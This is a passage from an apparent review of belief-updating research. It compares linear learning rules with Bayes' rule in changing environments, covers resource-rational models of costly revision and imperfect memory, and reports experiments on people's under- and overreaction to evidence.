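Wilson and colleagues run several linear rules side by side, each with its own constant rate, and give more weight to the rules that have predicted recent observations well. Adding a second rule to the first produced the largest improvement. In one simulation, they used 18 rules to track a success rate that had a 5% chance of changing on each trial. The mean squared error was 0.041, compared with 0.037 for the full Bayesian method. When they tracked a jumping mean instead, the error was 16.4 for the linear rules and 13.9 for the Bayesian method.

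### A state that switches

Muth's result applies to numerical quantities. Klumpp asks how well the linear rule works when the hidden state is one of K categories, such as which of several products is in fashion. In each period, the state stays the same with probability 1 − ε and otherwise switches to one of the other states, all equally likely. A signal then indicates the true state with probability p and otherwise indicates one of the wrong states, all equally likely.

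The forecaster chooses one of K actions before seeing each signal, and earns 1 if the action matches the signal and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a shopkeeper can display only one product each day, and that day's customer buys only what is on display. The signal is the product the customer asks for. The shopkeeper learns this whatever is on display, so there is no reason to experiment.

The best action always matches the most probable state. Under the linear rule, the forecaster moves the probability of the state named by the latest signal a share α of the way towards 1, and the other probabilities the same share of the way towards 0. If there are two states and the state switches with probability ε = 0.05 each period, a Bayesian who gives a state probability q after the latest signal gives it probability 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) for the next period.

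Both rules give more weight to recent signals. With p = 0.75 and even starting odds, a signal for state 1 followed by one for state 2 leaves the Bayesian with a probability of 0.471 for state 1 and the linear forecaster with α = 0.22 at 0.476. If the signals come in the opposite order, the probabilities are 0.529 and 0.524. The linear rule's sensitivity to order would be a mistake if the state were fixed, but here it is almost the same as that of Bayes' rule.

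The rules differ more after a long run of identical signals. A Bayesian never becomes certain, because the state could have just switched. In this example, the Bayesian's probability for either state never exceeds 0.93, while the linear forecaster's approaches 1. The table shows how the probability of state 1 changes when a very long run of signals for state 1 is followed by signals for state 2.

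| Signals for state 2 | Bayes' rule | α = 0.05 | α = 0.22 | α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The Bayesian and the forecaster with α = 0.22 both change their action after the third signal, although the Bayesian's probability is 0.30 and the forecaster's is 0.47. The forecaster changes after two signals if α is 0.45 and after 14 if α is 0.05.

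Klumpp simulated about 200,000 periods of this case for every learning rate from 0.01 to 0.50. At the rate with the fewest errors, 0.22, the linear forecaster chose a different action from the Bayesian in 2% of periods, compared with 20% at a rate of 0.05 and 12.5% at 0.45. A forecaster with a high learning rate mistakes stray signals for a switch, while one with a low rate takes several periods to recognize a real switch. The slow forecaster also spends a long time near a probability of one half, where a single stray signal can change its decision.

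The differences in payoff were much smaller. The Bayesian earned about 0.65 per period, while someone who ignored the signals would earn 0.5. A forecaster who learned the previous state exactly before each choice would earn 0.725. A forecaster using the linear rule at its best rate earned 99.84% of the Bayesian's payoff, and more than 99% of the Bayesian's gain over someone who ignored the signals.

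Such a small difference would be hard to detect from results alone. Klumpp compared a Bayesian and a linear forecaster, each with its own signals, over 10,000 periods, and repeated the comparison 4,000 times. The linear forecaster earned more in 47% of the comparisons. The Bayesian did significantly better at the 5% level in 9.3% of them, when chance alone would produce 5%.

Klumpp tried five other two-state settings, with a switching probability of 0.05 or 0.15 and signals that were 65%, 75% or 85% accurate. In each, the best linear rule disagreed with the Bayesian in at most 2.1% of periods and earned practically the same payoff. The learning rate that earned the most was higher when signals were more accurate and when switches were more frequent. At a switching probability of 0.05, it was 0.14 for signals with 65% accuracy and 0.31 for signals with 85% accuracy. The exact rate often mattered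 little. For example, with 85% accuracy and a switching probability of 0.05, any rate from 0.15 to 0.49 achieved at least 90% of the Bayesian's gain over someone who ignored the signals.

### When copying the last signal is optimal

In some environments the linear rule loses nothing at all. Klumpp proves that the Bayesian simply chooses the action that matches the last signal whenever

ε ≥ p(1 − p)(K − 1) / (p(K − 2) + 1)

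Any linear rule with a learning rate of at least one half then leads to the same choices, because a single signal raises the probability of the state it indicates above one half.

With two states, copying the latest signal is optimal when ε ≥ p(1 − p), where ε is the switching probability and p is the signal accuracy. At ε = p(1 − p), the highest probability the Bayesian can assign to either state before the next signal is p, and a contrary signal lowers it to one half. If switches are more frequent, this maximum is below p, so one contrary signal always reverses the decision. For signals with 85% accuracy the threshold is 0.1275, so copying is optimal at a switching probability of 0.15. For signals with 75% accuracy the threshold is 0.1875. If the signals are always right, copying is optimal at any switching probability in the model.

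A linear forecaster and a Bayesian can choose the same actions while holding different beliefs. For example, a linear forecaster with a rate of 0.9 assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to the most recently named state, even in an environment where the Bayesian's probabilities never exceed 0.8.

### More than two states

Adding states gives a linear forecaster more ways to choose the wrong action. Klumpp first kept the switching probability at 0.05 and the signal accuracy at 0.75 while raising the number of states to ten. The best linear rule still earned 99.3% of the Bayesian payoff. But this is an easy version of the problem, because the true state is still far more likely than any other state to produce the signal that matches it.

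Klumpp then made the signals less accurate as the number of states grew, so that the signal was always three times as likely to name the true state as any particular wrong one. With ten states, this gives an accuracy of 25%. The best linear rule now led to a different action from the Bayesian's in at least 9.2% of periods, up from 3.7% with three states. Even so, it captured 98.2% of the Bayesian's gain over random choice. The linear rule captured at least 90% with any learning rate from 0.03 to 0.12. These rates are low because such weak signals are informative only when the forecaster combines many of them.

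### Why wrong beliefs cost so little

A wrong belief affects the payoff only if it changes the action. With two states, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same choice. When the action does change, the cost depends on how sure the Bayesian was. Suppose the Bayesian gives the more likely state a probability of b. Choosing the other action then lowers the expected payoff by

(2b − 1)(2p − 1)

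With p = 0.75, a wrong choice costs 0.01 if b is 0.51 and 0.40 if b is 0.90.

Klumpp found that a well-chosen linear rule makes its errors mostly when the Bayesian is close to indifferent. The example with p = 0.75 and ε = 0.05 gives a rough estimate of how close. The linear forecaster lost about 0.001 per period and made a wrong choice in 2% of periods, so the average loss per wrong choice was about 0.05. That corresponds to a Bayesian probability of about 0.55 by the formula above.

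### Tasks in which beliefs matter more

This protection disappears when the forecaster has to report a probability. Under the common squared-error score, reporting a probability other than the Bayesian one raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference between them. After the third contrary signal in the table, the linear forecaster with α = 0.22 would choose the right action but report 0.47 instead of 0.30, raising the expected penalty by about 0.03.

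Klumpp examined a similar case in which people divide their resources between two activities instead of choosing one and value the payoff by its logarithm. The best division then depends on the exact probability of each state. At a switching probability of 0.05, the best linear rule captured between 92% and 94% of the Bayesian's gain over an even split.

At a switching probability of 0.15, the linear forecaster captured about 99%, but only after Klumpp allowed it to pull every probability towards one half by a fixed proportion. In the corrected rules that did best, the highest possible probability was between 0.78 and 0.84. This approximates the Bayesian ceiling, which is 0.79 for signals with 75% accuracy.

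Uneven stakes cause a related problem, because the decision then depends on a probability other than one half. Suppose the shopkeeper can pay 1 a day to keep a reserve of the second product, and having no reserve costs 20 if that product is in fashion. The reserve is worth paying for whenever the second product has more than a 5% chance of being in fashion. With p = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, the Bayesian probability never falls below 7.3%, so a Bayesian always keeps the reserve. A linear forecaster with α = 0.22 who starts from even odds gives it up after ten requests in a row for the first product, when the linear probability has fallen to 4.2%. This saves 1 a day but adds an expected daily loss of 1.46.

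### Rules tuned to another environment

Most of these favourable results also depend on matching the learning rate to the environment. The rate of 0.27 is best for a drifting mean with s = 0.1. If the mean stops drifting, a forecaster who keeps that rate has a mean squared error 16% above the minimum. If the drift variance instead grows tenfold, the best rate becomes 0.62, and a forecaster who keeps 0.27 has an error 26% above the minimum.

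The log-odds rule has a similar weakness. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* writes Bayes' rule in log odds for a state that switches between two values. The Bayesian adds up all the evidence if the switching probability is zero, and ignores everything before the latest signal if it is one half. In between, the Bayesian discounts old evidence, and discounts strong beliefs proportionally more than weak ones. A log-odds rule with a constant weight below 1 on the prior discounts all beliefs by the same proportion.

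Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task*, simulated a linear rule that discounts earlier evidence at a constant rate. The task plays a stream of clicks on the left and another on the right, one faster than the other. The two click rates swap sides at random about once a second, and the observer must say which side is currently faster. With the best constant discount, the linear rule was almost as accurate as Bayes' rule. But the best constant discount depends on how informative the clicks are, whereas the Bayesian discount depends only on the current belief and the switching rate.

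Radillo and colleagues chose the discount for streams of 2 and 8.5 clicks a second, then tested the linear rule on streams of 12 and 53, which were easier to tell apart. The linear rule was 5% less accurate than Bayes' rule because it did not take full advantage of the better evidence. It was also more sensitive to a badly chosen discount than Bayes' rule was to a wrong estimate of the switching rate, except when the evidence was so weak or so strong that the choice hardly mattered.

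If the environment itself keeps changing, no constant rate stays right for long. Klumpp points out that when the switching probability varies, a forecaster has to learn both the state and the speed of change, which makes both Bayesian and linear learning harder. *Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) addresses the equivalent problem for a drifting mean, where the ratio s changes over time. Shephard's method runs a thousand or more Kalman filters in parallel, each with its own history of s, and uses the data to determine which ones to keep. He applied it to quarterly US inflation.

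## Which updating rule is best when computation or memory is costly

The comparisons so far have taken an updating rule as given and measured how much accuracy it loses. Researchers can also start with a forecaster's limits and work out which rule does best within them. A forecaster for whom changing a belief takes effort does best by underreacting to evidence, while one for whom remembering past observations takes effort usually does best by responding strongly to the latest observation.

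### Deriving a rule from a limit

Lieder and Griffiths divide resource-rational analysis into five steps. The researcher describes the problem and its ideal solution, then lists the mental operations that people might use to approximate that solution and what each one costs. The next step is to find the procedure with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

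The researcher then compares this procedure with people's behaviour. If the two disagree, the researcher revises the description of the problem or the assumed limits and tries again.

Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have already mostly solved this optimisation problem and left people with simple procedures. People therefore do not have to solve it in their heads, which would take more thought than the original task. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect the procedures to be perfect, because evolution and learning also have limits.

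### Costly revision

Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, apply this method to belief revision. They assume that a person wants to get close to the Bayesian posterior but pays for moving away from the old belief. They measure both distances by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of a belief q from another belief p, written D(q, p), is the sum over all possible states of

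q × ln(q / p)

It is zero if the two beliefs are identical and positive otherwise. Let p be the Bayesian posterior, q₀ the old belief, and κ the price of moving one unit away from it. The person picks the new belief q that minimises

D(q, p) + κ × D(q, q₀)

Writing out the two sums and collecting the logarithms turns this into (1 + κ) times the sum of

q × ln( q / (p^(1/(1+κ)) × q₀^(κ/(1+κ))) )

Apart from a constant, this sum is the divergence of q from a weighted geometric average of the Bayesian posterior and the old belief. It is smallest when q is proportional to that average. The Bayesian posterior is itself proportional to the likelihood times q₀, so the two exponents on q₀ add up to 1, and the best new belief is proportional to

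likelihood^(1/(1+κ)) × old belief

This is Bayes' rule with a "tempered" likelihood, which is the likelihood raised to a power between 0 and 1. In log odds, the rule gives the prior a weight of 1 and the evidence a weight of 1/(1 + κ).

Suppose someone starts with even odds between two urns and draws one red ball, with a likelihood ratio of 7:3 in favour of the mostly red urn. If κ is 1, the exponent is one half, so the odds become √(7/3), or 1.53 to 1. The probability of the mostly red urn is then 0.60, where Bayes' rule gives 0.70. Moving to 0.70 would produce a divergence of 0.082 from the old belief, and staying at 0.50 would leave a divergence of 0.087 from the correct answer. At 0.60, the two divergences add up to 0.043.

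The tempered rule slows learning. With κ = 1, four red balls have the same effect as two under Bayes' rule, but a person who saw enough balls would still become almost certain of the right urn. Unlike under the linear rule, old evidence does not fade. In urn studies, the fitted weight on the prior is close to 1 and the weight on the evidence is well below 1, as the tempered rule predicts.

The measure of computation is harder to defend. The tempered rule uses the same likelihoods as Bayes' rule and adds a multiplication, so it saves no arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues instead have in mind approximate methods that move from the old belief toward the posterior in steps, so moving further takes more steps. A journal version, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), relates the rule to several such methods.

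But the distance a belief moves can be a poor guide to the effort involved. Reading a label on the urn moves someone from 0.5 to near certainty at once, while hours of weighing mixed evidence can leave them close to where they started. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the Kullback–Leibler divergence may be the wrong measure.

### A fixed price or a fixed budget

A fixed penalty rate gives all evidence the same weight, however strong it is. A fixed limit on each update reduces the weight of strong evidence only. Suppose the new belief can never diverge from the old one by more than 0.05. A weak signal stays within this limit and gets its full Bayesian weight, but a strong signal moves the belief only as far as the limit allows. The table shows the belief after one signal, starting from even odds.

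| Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Fixed price, κ = 1 | Fixed budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 7:3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 9:1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

With the fixed price, the evidence always has a weight of 0.5. With the fixed budget, the weight falls from 1 to 0.77 to 0.30 as the signal gets stronger. Urn studies have found this kind of decline, and Zhu and colleagues reproduce it by holding the total cost of each update at 0.1. However, a strict budget cannot be literally right, because it would leave the belief at 0.66 even after near-perfect evidence.

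The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the tempered rule from a budget that has to hold only on average across the signals in a task. The person can use more of it on strong signals and less on weak ones, and the same weight applies to every signal. That weight still depends on the task. With an average budget of 0.022, it is 0.5 for the first draw if every signal is 7:3, but 0.19 if every signal is 9:1. Under both kinds of budget, the weight should therefore be lower in a session with stronger signals. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by mixing strong and weak signals in the same session.

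### Costly memory

The tempered rule assumes that people remember their old beliefs perfectly. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024) drops that assumption. Its forecaster sees the current observation exactly and calculates correctly, but has only a noisy memory of the past.

In the simplest version, each observation equals a fixed, unknown mean plus independent noise with variance σ². Before seeing any data, the forecaster expects the mean to be zero, with variance Ω. The best forecast of the next observation is the forecaster's estimate of the mean.

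Each period begins with the remembered estimate, m, and the uncertainty that remains about the mean, Σ. The forecaster sees the observation X and computes

new estimate = m + k(X − m), where k = Σ / (Σ + σ²)

This is the Kalman filter from the previous section, and with perfect memory k would fall towards zero. But here the forecaster must carry the new estimate into the next period through an imperfect memory. The forecaster cannot look up old observations, so any information lost in this step cannot be recovered.

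Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues let the forecaster choose what to remember, including a separate noisy record of every past observation. They prove that it is best to remember only the current estimate. Nothing else about the past would improve later forecasts, so storing it would waste capacity. What the forecaster retrieves in the next period is

next m = r × new estimate + random noise

The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how accurate the memory is. It also shrinks the retrieved value towards zero, the forecaster's starting expectation, because a noisy memory should get less weight than an exact one.

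The penalty for using memory depends on the mutual information between what the forecaster knew and what they later retrieve, which is the average amount that learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals −½ ln(1 − r). Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A one-bit memory has an r of 0.75, a two-bit memory has an r of 0.94, and perfect memory (r = 1) would take infinitely many bits.

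The uncertainty at the start of the next period is

next Σ = (1 − r) × Ω + r × (uncertainty after seeing X)

With a one-bit memory and both Ω and σ² equal to 1, the first learning rate is 0.5, and the first observation reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5. Memory loss then raises it to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which gives a second learning rate of 0.38. The next two rates are 0.35 and 0.34, and the rate settles at one third. From then on, each observation reduces the uncertainty from 0.50 to 0.33 and memory loss raises it back to 0.50, so the forecaster never learns the mean, even though the mean is constant.

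In the long run, the latest observation has a weight of 0.33 in the estimate, the one before it 0.17, and the one before that 0.08. An observation's weight halves each period because it is multiplied by r(1 − k), or 0.75 × 0.67. Under the linear rule with α = 1/3, it would be multiplied by two thirds. The linear rule also lacks the memory noise and the pull towards the starting expectation, which has a weight of one third however much data the forecaster has seen.

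A larger memory brings the forecaster closer to the Bayesian with perfect recall. The table gives the long-run results for Ω = σ². The last column shows how much the forecaster's mean squared error in predicting the next observation exceeds that of someone who knows the mean, averaged over the forecaster's prior beliefs about the mean.

| Memory | Long-run learning rate | Share of weight an old observation keeps each period | Excess error |
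|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 bit | 0.33 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 2 bits | 0.20 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 3 bits | 0.11 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A forecaster with perfect memory who thought the mean was drifting would also keep responding to new observations. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues show that a suitable belief about drift produces exactly the same learning rates as a noisy memory. But with perfect memory, two people with the same data and the same belief about drift would make identical forecasts, whereas memory noise makes people disagree. It is also unclear why experience would not correct a mistaken belief in drift. People with noisy memories can know that the mean is fixed and still keep revising their estimates of it.

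The model also applies to series with persistence ρ. The best forecast of the next observation is then

(1 − ρ) × estimate of the mean + ρ × latest observation

The second term is correct, so any overreaction must come from the estimate of the mean, whose weight shrinks as ρ rises. If an observation one unit higher raises that estimate by one third of a unit, the forecast rises by 0.33 when ρ is 0, although it should not change. When ρ is 0.9, the forecast rises by 0.93 and should rise by 0.90. Overreaction should therefore be greatest in series with no persistence, and forecasters in laboratory experiments show this pattern.

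When the series is persistent, the forecaster needs both the estimated mean and the latest observation in the next period, but the best memory holds a single number that combines the two, with a negative weight on the latest observation. The weight is negative because part of the next observation is carried over from the latest one, and only the remainder is new evidence about the mean.

For memory, too, a fixed limit and a per-unit penalty have different effects. The calculations above use a fixed capacity. If each unit of information instead carries a penalty, the best memory usually becomes less precise as the penalty rises, but it can also drop suddenly to nothing. With no persistence and an initial uncertainty ten times the variance of an observation, a fairly informative memory is worth keeping until the penalty reaches about 0.28 times that variance per nat (1.44 bits). Above that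 level, it is best to remember nothing.

### Why the two costs produce opposite errors

The next table compares the two models' learning rates for a fixed mean with Ω = σ², using κ = 1 for costly revision and one bit for costly memory. When the noise is normal, tempering the likelihood has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance by 1 + κ.

| Observation | Bayes' rule | Costly revision | Costly memory |
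|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5th | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

When revising a forecast takes effort, the forecaster underreacts most at the start, and the learning rate nearly matches the Bayesian rate by the 20th observation. When remembering takes effort, the first response is exactly right because there is nothing yet to forget. Overreaction appears only later, when the memory-limited learning rate stops falling while the Bayesian rate continues to fall, so an experimenter who looked only at the first few responses could easily miss it.

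The memory-limited forecaster overreacts relative to one who remembers everything, but each revision is correct given what it can recall. It also gives too little weight to the past as a whole. After a long series with a true mean of 9, the one-bit forecaster's estimates average 6 because of the pull towards zero.

The way an experimenter presents the data should also matter. If all past observations are on the screen when people forecast, a limit on memory has no effect, and the model predicts the ordinary Bayesian forecast. If reading the screen took effort, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues would expect people to underreact to every observation equally. They cite older experiments in which recent items had more influence when people updated after each item than when they gave one answer at the end. The direction of this difference fits a theory based on sequential memory, though the model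 does not cover a single final answer.

### A memory with only a few states

Some limits on memory favour ignoring evidence. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover (1970) studied a person who sees a very long series of signals about two hypotheses but can remember only which of m states they are in. For the urns with likelihood ratios of 7:3, the lowest long-run error rate that such a person can approach is

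1 / (1 + (7/3)^(m−1))

This is 30% for two states, the same as guessing from the latest ball alone, and 16% for three.

The three states might stand for "mostly red", "unsure" and "mostly not red". Someone who moves one state with every ball, and guesses at random when unsure, is wrong 25% of the time. To get close to 16%, the person has to ignore almost all contrary balls while in an end state, leaving only after a rare few chosen at random. This works because contrary balls are more common when the person is in the wrong end state, so mistaken beliefs end sooner than correct ones.

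Andrea Wilson (2014) modelled a similar person who may have to make a decision after any signal. Here too, the best use of a small memory involves ignoring contrary evidence for long periods, which looks like confirmation bias. Limited memory therefore leads to overreaction in the model of Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues partly because their forecaster remembers a number that can take any value. A forecaster who remembers only a few coarse categories cannot make small adjustments, and often does better not to adjust at all.

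### A few mental samples

People could also save effort by imagining a few possible outcomes, drawn in proportion to their probabilities, without calculating those probabilities. Suppose the correct probability of state A is 0.7. Someone who acts on one imagined outcome is right 58% of the time, like the learner in Bush and Mosteller's model. Following the majority of three imagined outcomes raises accuracy to 61%, and always choosing A raises it to 70%.

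Lieder and Griffiths describe a "one-and-done" analysis that chooses the number of samples that maximizes expected performance minus a penalty for the time the samples take. A similar calculation can instead maximize the number of correct decisions per unit of time. One sample is best if each sample adds 10% to the time a decision would otherwise take, and three are best if each adds 2%.

Researchers have explained some real judgments as based on very small samples. In one model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running a few noisy mental simulations of it. Levy notes in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that the model's creators put the number of simulations at three to seven.

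Independent samples make judgments noisy but do not bias the average estimate. Other sampling methods begin at an initial guess and move away from it in small steps, so a person who stops early stays too close to that guess. Davis notes in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that some researchers explain anchoring this way, where anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay near a number the person has already considered. If the initial guess is the old forecast, stopping early produces underreaction.

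Davis objects to the assumption that people with limited resources should approximate Bayes' rule. A simple method with no connection to Bayes' rule can outperform an approximation that uses the same resources. He also argues that researchers should ask how people represent a task, because a different representation may let a different method work with little computation or memory. The linear rule is an example, since it represents the past as a single running average.

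### Models that are too simple

Andreas Fuster, David Laibson and Brock Mendel (2010) limit the statistical model that people fit to the data. They assume that people predict a series from only a few of its most recent values, using the weights that best fit the past data. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues describe an example in which each value depends on the previous 40 but people consider no more than 10. People who predict this way can overreact to recent trends when they forecast far ahead.

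In a series where each value equals a new random shock plus 0.8 times the previous shock, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.49, and values two periods apart have none. A forecaster who uses only the latest value correctly expects 49% of its deviation from the mean to remain after one period. Applying the same rule twice to forecast two periods ahead gives 0.49², or 24%, but the correct figure is zero.

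Other series produce the opposite error. Suppose a series is the sum of a slow component with persistence 0.9 and temporary noise of equal variance. Its correlation with its own past values is 0.45 at one period and 0.41 at two, but the forecaster who squares 0.45 expects only 20% of a deviation to remain after two periods. Pooya Molavi, Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi and Andrea Vedolin studied a more general constraint, a limit on the number of hidden factors in people's models, and related the predictable errors at each horizon to the properties of the true series.

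This theory predicts no error when the true series is simple enough for people's models to capture. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues object that laboratory forecasters overreact even when only the latest value helps predict the next one, and that they overreact most when past values don't help at all.

### Can a cost justify any bias?

With so many possible limits, a researcher could choose one to suit almost any result. For example, they could explain underreaction by assuming that revising a prediction takes effort, and overreaction by assuming that using memory does. The method adds to the problem because its last step allows the researcher to change the assumed limits when the predictions fail. Several of the replies published with Lieder and Griffiths's article raised this concern. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that there was no principled way to choose the limits, and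 that existing studies had made very different choices.

Some models are even more flexible. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) combines a cost of revising beliefs with a personal value for holding particular ones, and its simulations produce confirmation bias and polarised attitudes. Choosing both the cost and which beliefs people value lets a researcher fit many more patterns than choosing the cost alone.

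Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers must either base the limits they assume on existing evidence or test them. Researchers can test a limit by estimating it from one set of responses and using it to predict another. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues did this by fitting their memory model to forecasts one period ahead and comparing it with forecasts for later periods. Experimenters can also change the limit directly. For example, displaying past data should remove the effects of costly memory but leave those of costly revision.

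Zhu and colleagues' account of children's reasoning is a weaker test. In earlier experiments, the share of Bayesian answers rose between preschool and adulthood. The tempered rule reproduces this rise if the computational cost falls in equal steps from 1 to 0.1 across eight age groups. But Zhu and colleagues assumed these values rather than measuring them, and many theories would predict that children improve with age. *Differences in learning across the lifespan emerge via resource-rational computations* (2025) applies the same general idea to age differences in a repeated prediction task.

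These costs cannot easily explain some other results. In *“Anti-Bayesian” updating in cognition and perception*, Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues point to cases in which people update in the opposite direction to the one Bayes' rule requires. In belief polarisation, contrary evidence can strengthen a belief. In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect larger objects to weigh more. The tempered rule can reduce the size of a revision, but no value of κ reverses its direction.

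The explanation may be something other than costly revision. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that such reversals in judgments of magnitude are consistent with Bayesian inference, given certain assumptions about how the brain encodes magnitudes. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, defends Bayesian accounts against a broader version of Mandelbaum's argument, and neither defence assumes that revision is costly.

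Levy accepts that resource-rational analysis may be a useful research method but denies that it can show that people's beliefs are rational. Making the best use of limited effort is about choosing means to an end, whereas Bayes' rule is a standard for what to believe given the evidence. On this view, the person who answers 0.60 in the urn problem may have been sensible to stop there, but the evidence still supports 0.70.

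## Experiments in which people judge a fixed unknown state

When people judge something that does not change, they usually revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. But they overreact to very weak evidence, and often do so when they have more than two possibilities to consider. In some experiments, mildly favourable evidence makes them less confident, as the linear rule predicts.

### Edwards's urn task

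Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied these judgments with urns of balls or bags of poker chips. In an example from Ward Edwards, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

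The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and each remaining red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3. That gives odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the correct probability is 0.97. Most people answered about 0.7, which would be right after a single red chip and is a quarter of the required change in log odds.

Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. He thought the main cause was "misaggregation", meaning that people understand what each chip indicates but combine this evidence badly. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, described two other explanations. People may misjudge how strongly a sample favours one bag, or they may avoid extreme answers. She expected all three to play a part.

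*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that people underreacted to about the same degree whatever the prior probabilities and the amount of data. They underreacted less when each chip was weaker evidence. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that people generally infer too little, even from small samples. It also found that people give too little weight to their priors, which is called base-rate neglect.

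### Grether's regression

Researchers use Grether's regression to measure the two errors separately. It estimates the weights δ on the prior and λ on the evidence with which the log-odds rule best fits people's answers. A λ below 1 indicates underreaction, and a δ below 1 indicates base-rate neglect. If every problem starts at even odds, the log prior odds are always zero and δ cannot be estimated. The experimenter therefore has to vary the starting odds or ask for a new answer after each draw, so that each answer can serve as the prior for the next.

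Zhu and colleagues pooled estimates from papers that Benjamin had collected and found an average weight of 0.47 on the evidence and 0.90 on the prior. Using the average answer to each problem, they then ran their own regressions on 127 observations from four papers in which people updated repeatedly. These regressions gave weights of 0.33 on the evidence and 0.95 on the prior.

In Edwards's example, a weight of 0.47 on the whole sample would give an answer of 0.83, and a weight of 0.33 would give 0.75. Both are higher than the typical answer of 0.7, but closer to it than to 0.97.

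A weight of 0.90 on the prior looks almost Bayesian, but the error builds up if people apply it after every draw. Suppose someone watches an endless series of chips from the mostly red bag. On average, each chip adds 0.4 × 0.847 = 0.34 to the correct log odds, because 70% of the chips are red and 30% are blue. With weights of 0.47 and 0.90, the person's log odds level off at an average of

0.47 × 0.34 / (1 − 0.90) = 1.6

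This corresponds to a probability of 0.83, however many chips the person sees.

The two estimates of the weight on the evidence have 95% confidence intervals of 0.46 to 0.48 and 0.29 to 0.36. These intervals are narrow because the calculation treats all the studies as measuring the same quantity. They do not overlap, so the weight probably depends on the task and the method of analysis.

The data on children that Zhu and colleagues reanalysed add little on this point, because they do not show whether the children who answered wrongly had moved too little or too far. The experiments also differed in how much information they gave the children.

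### Weak and strong signals

Most urn experiments use fairly strong evidence. In the studies that Benjamin reviewed, a single draw from a symmetric pair of urns pointed to the right urn at least 60% of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) also tested weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

In their first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card from either a green or a purple deck, with both decks equally likely. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds in the same proportion, so the card's suit was evidence about the deck. The more common suit made up between 50.5% and 95% of each deck, depending on the problem. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to work out. For instance, a person might see that 202 of 337 cards were spades.

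Augenblick and colleagues define the strength of a signal as the size of its log likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. They fitted this curve to nearly 4,000 judgments:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table shows what the curve implies for someone who starts at even odds.

| Correct answer | Answer from the fitted curve | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
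| 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

People overreacted when the correct answer was below about 0.64 and underreacted when it was above. Earlier researchers had mostly worked above that point, which helps explain why they found so much underreaction. The overreaction caused only small errors in probability. Giving a very weak signal nearly double its proper weight produces an error of about one percentage point, while underreaction to a signal of 0.90 produces an error of seven points.

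The curve also supports Edwards's view that people have trouble combining evidence. After a single draw with a likelihood ratio of 7:3, it gives 0.68, close to the correct 0.70. If people treated Edwards's 12 chips as one strong signal, the curve would give about 0.90, though the sample is slightly stronger than any signal in the experiment. The typical answer was only 0.7. In another part of the experiment, people reacted less to three cards shown at once than to a single card of the same total strength.

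The second experiment, also with 500 people, varied the prior. The green deck was one of two, three or four equally likely decks, so its prior probability was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 0.68, and people gave the prior nearly its full weight.

The third experiment used basketball instead of cards. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 fans the score, the time left and a team's chance of winning, then asked them to revise that chance after each of the next four possessions. A basket is weak evidence of the final result early in the game and much stronger evidence near the end. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. The same pattern therefore appears when people know the setting well and do not have to work with unfamiliar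 numbers. However, the benchmark here is a statistical estimate, while the card tasks have an exact correct answer.

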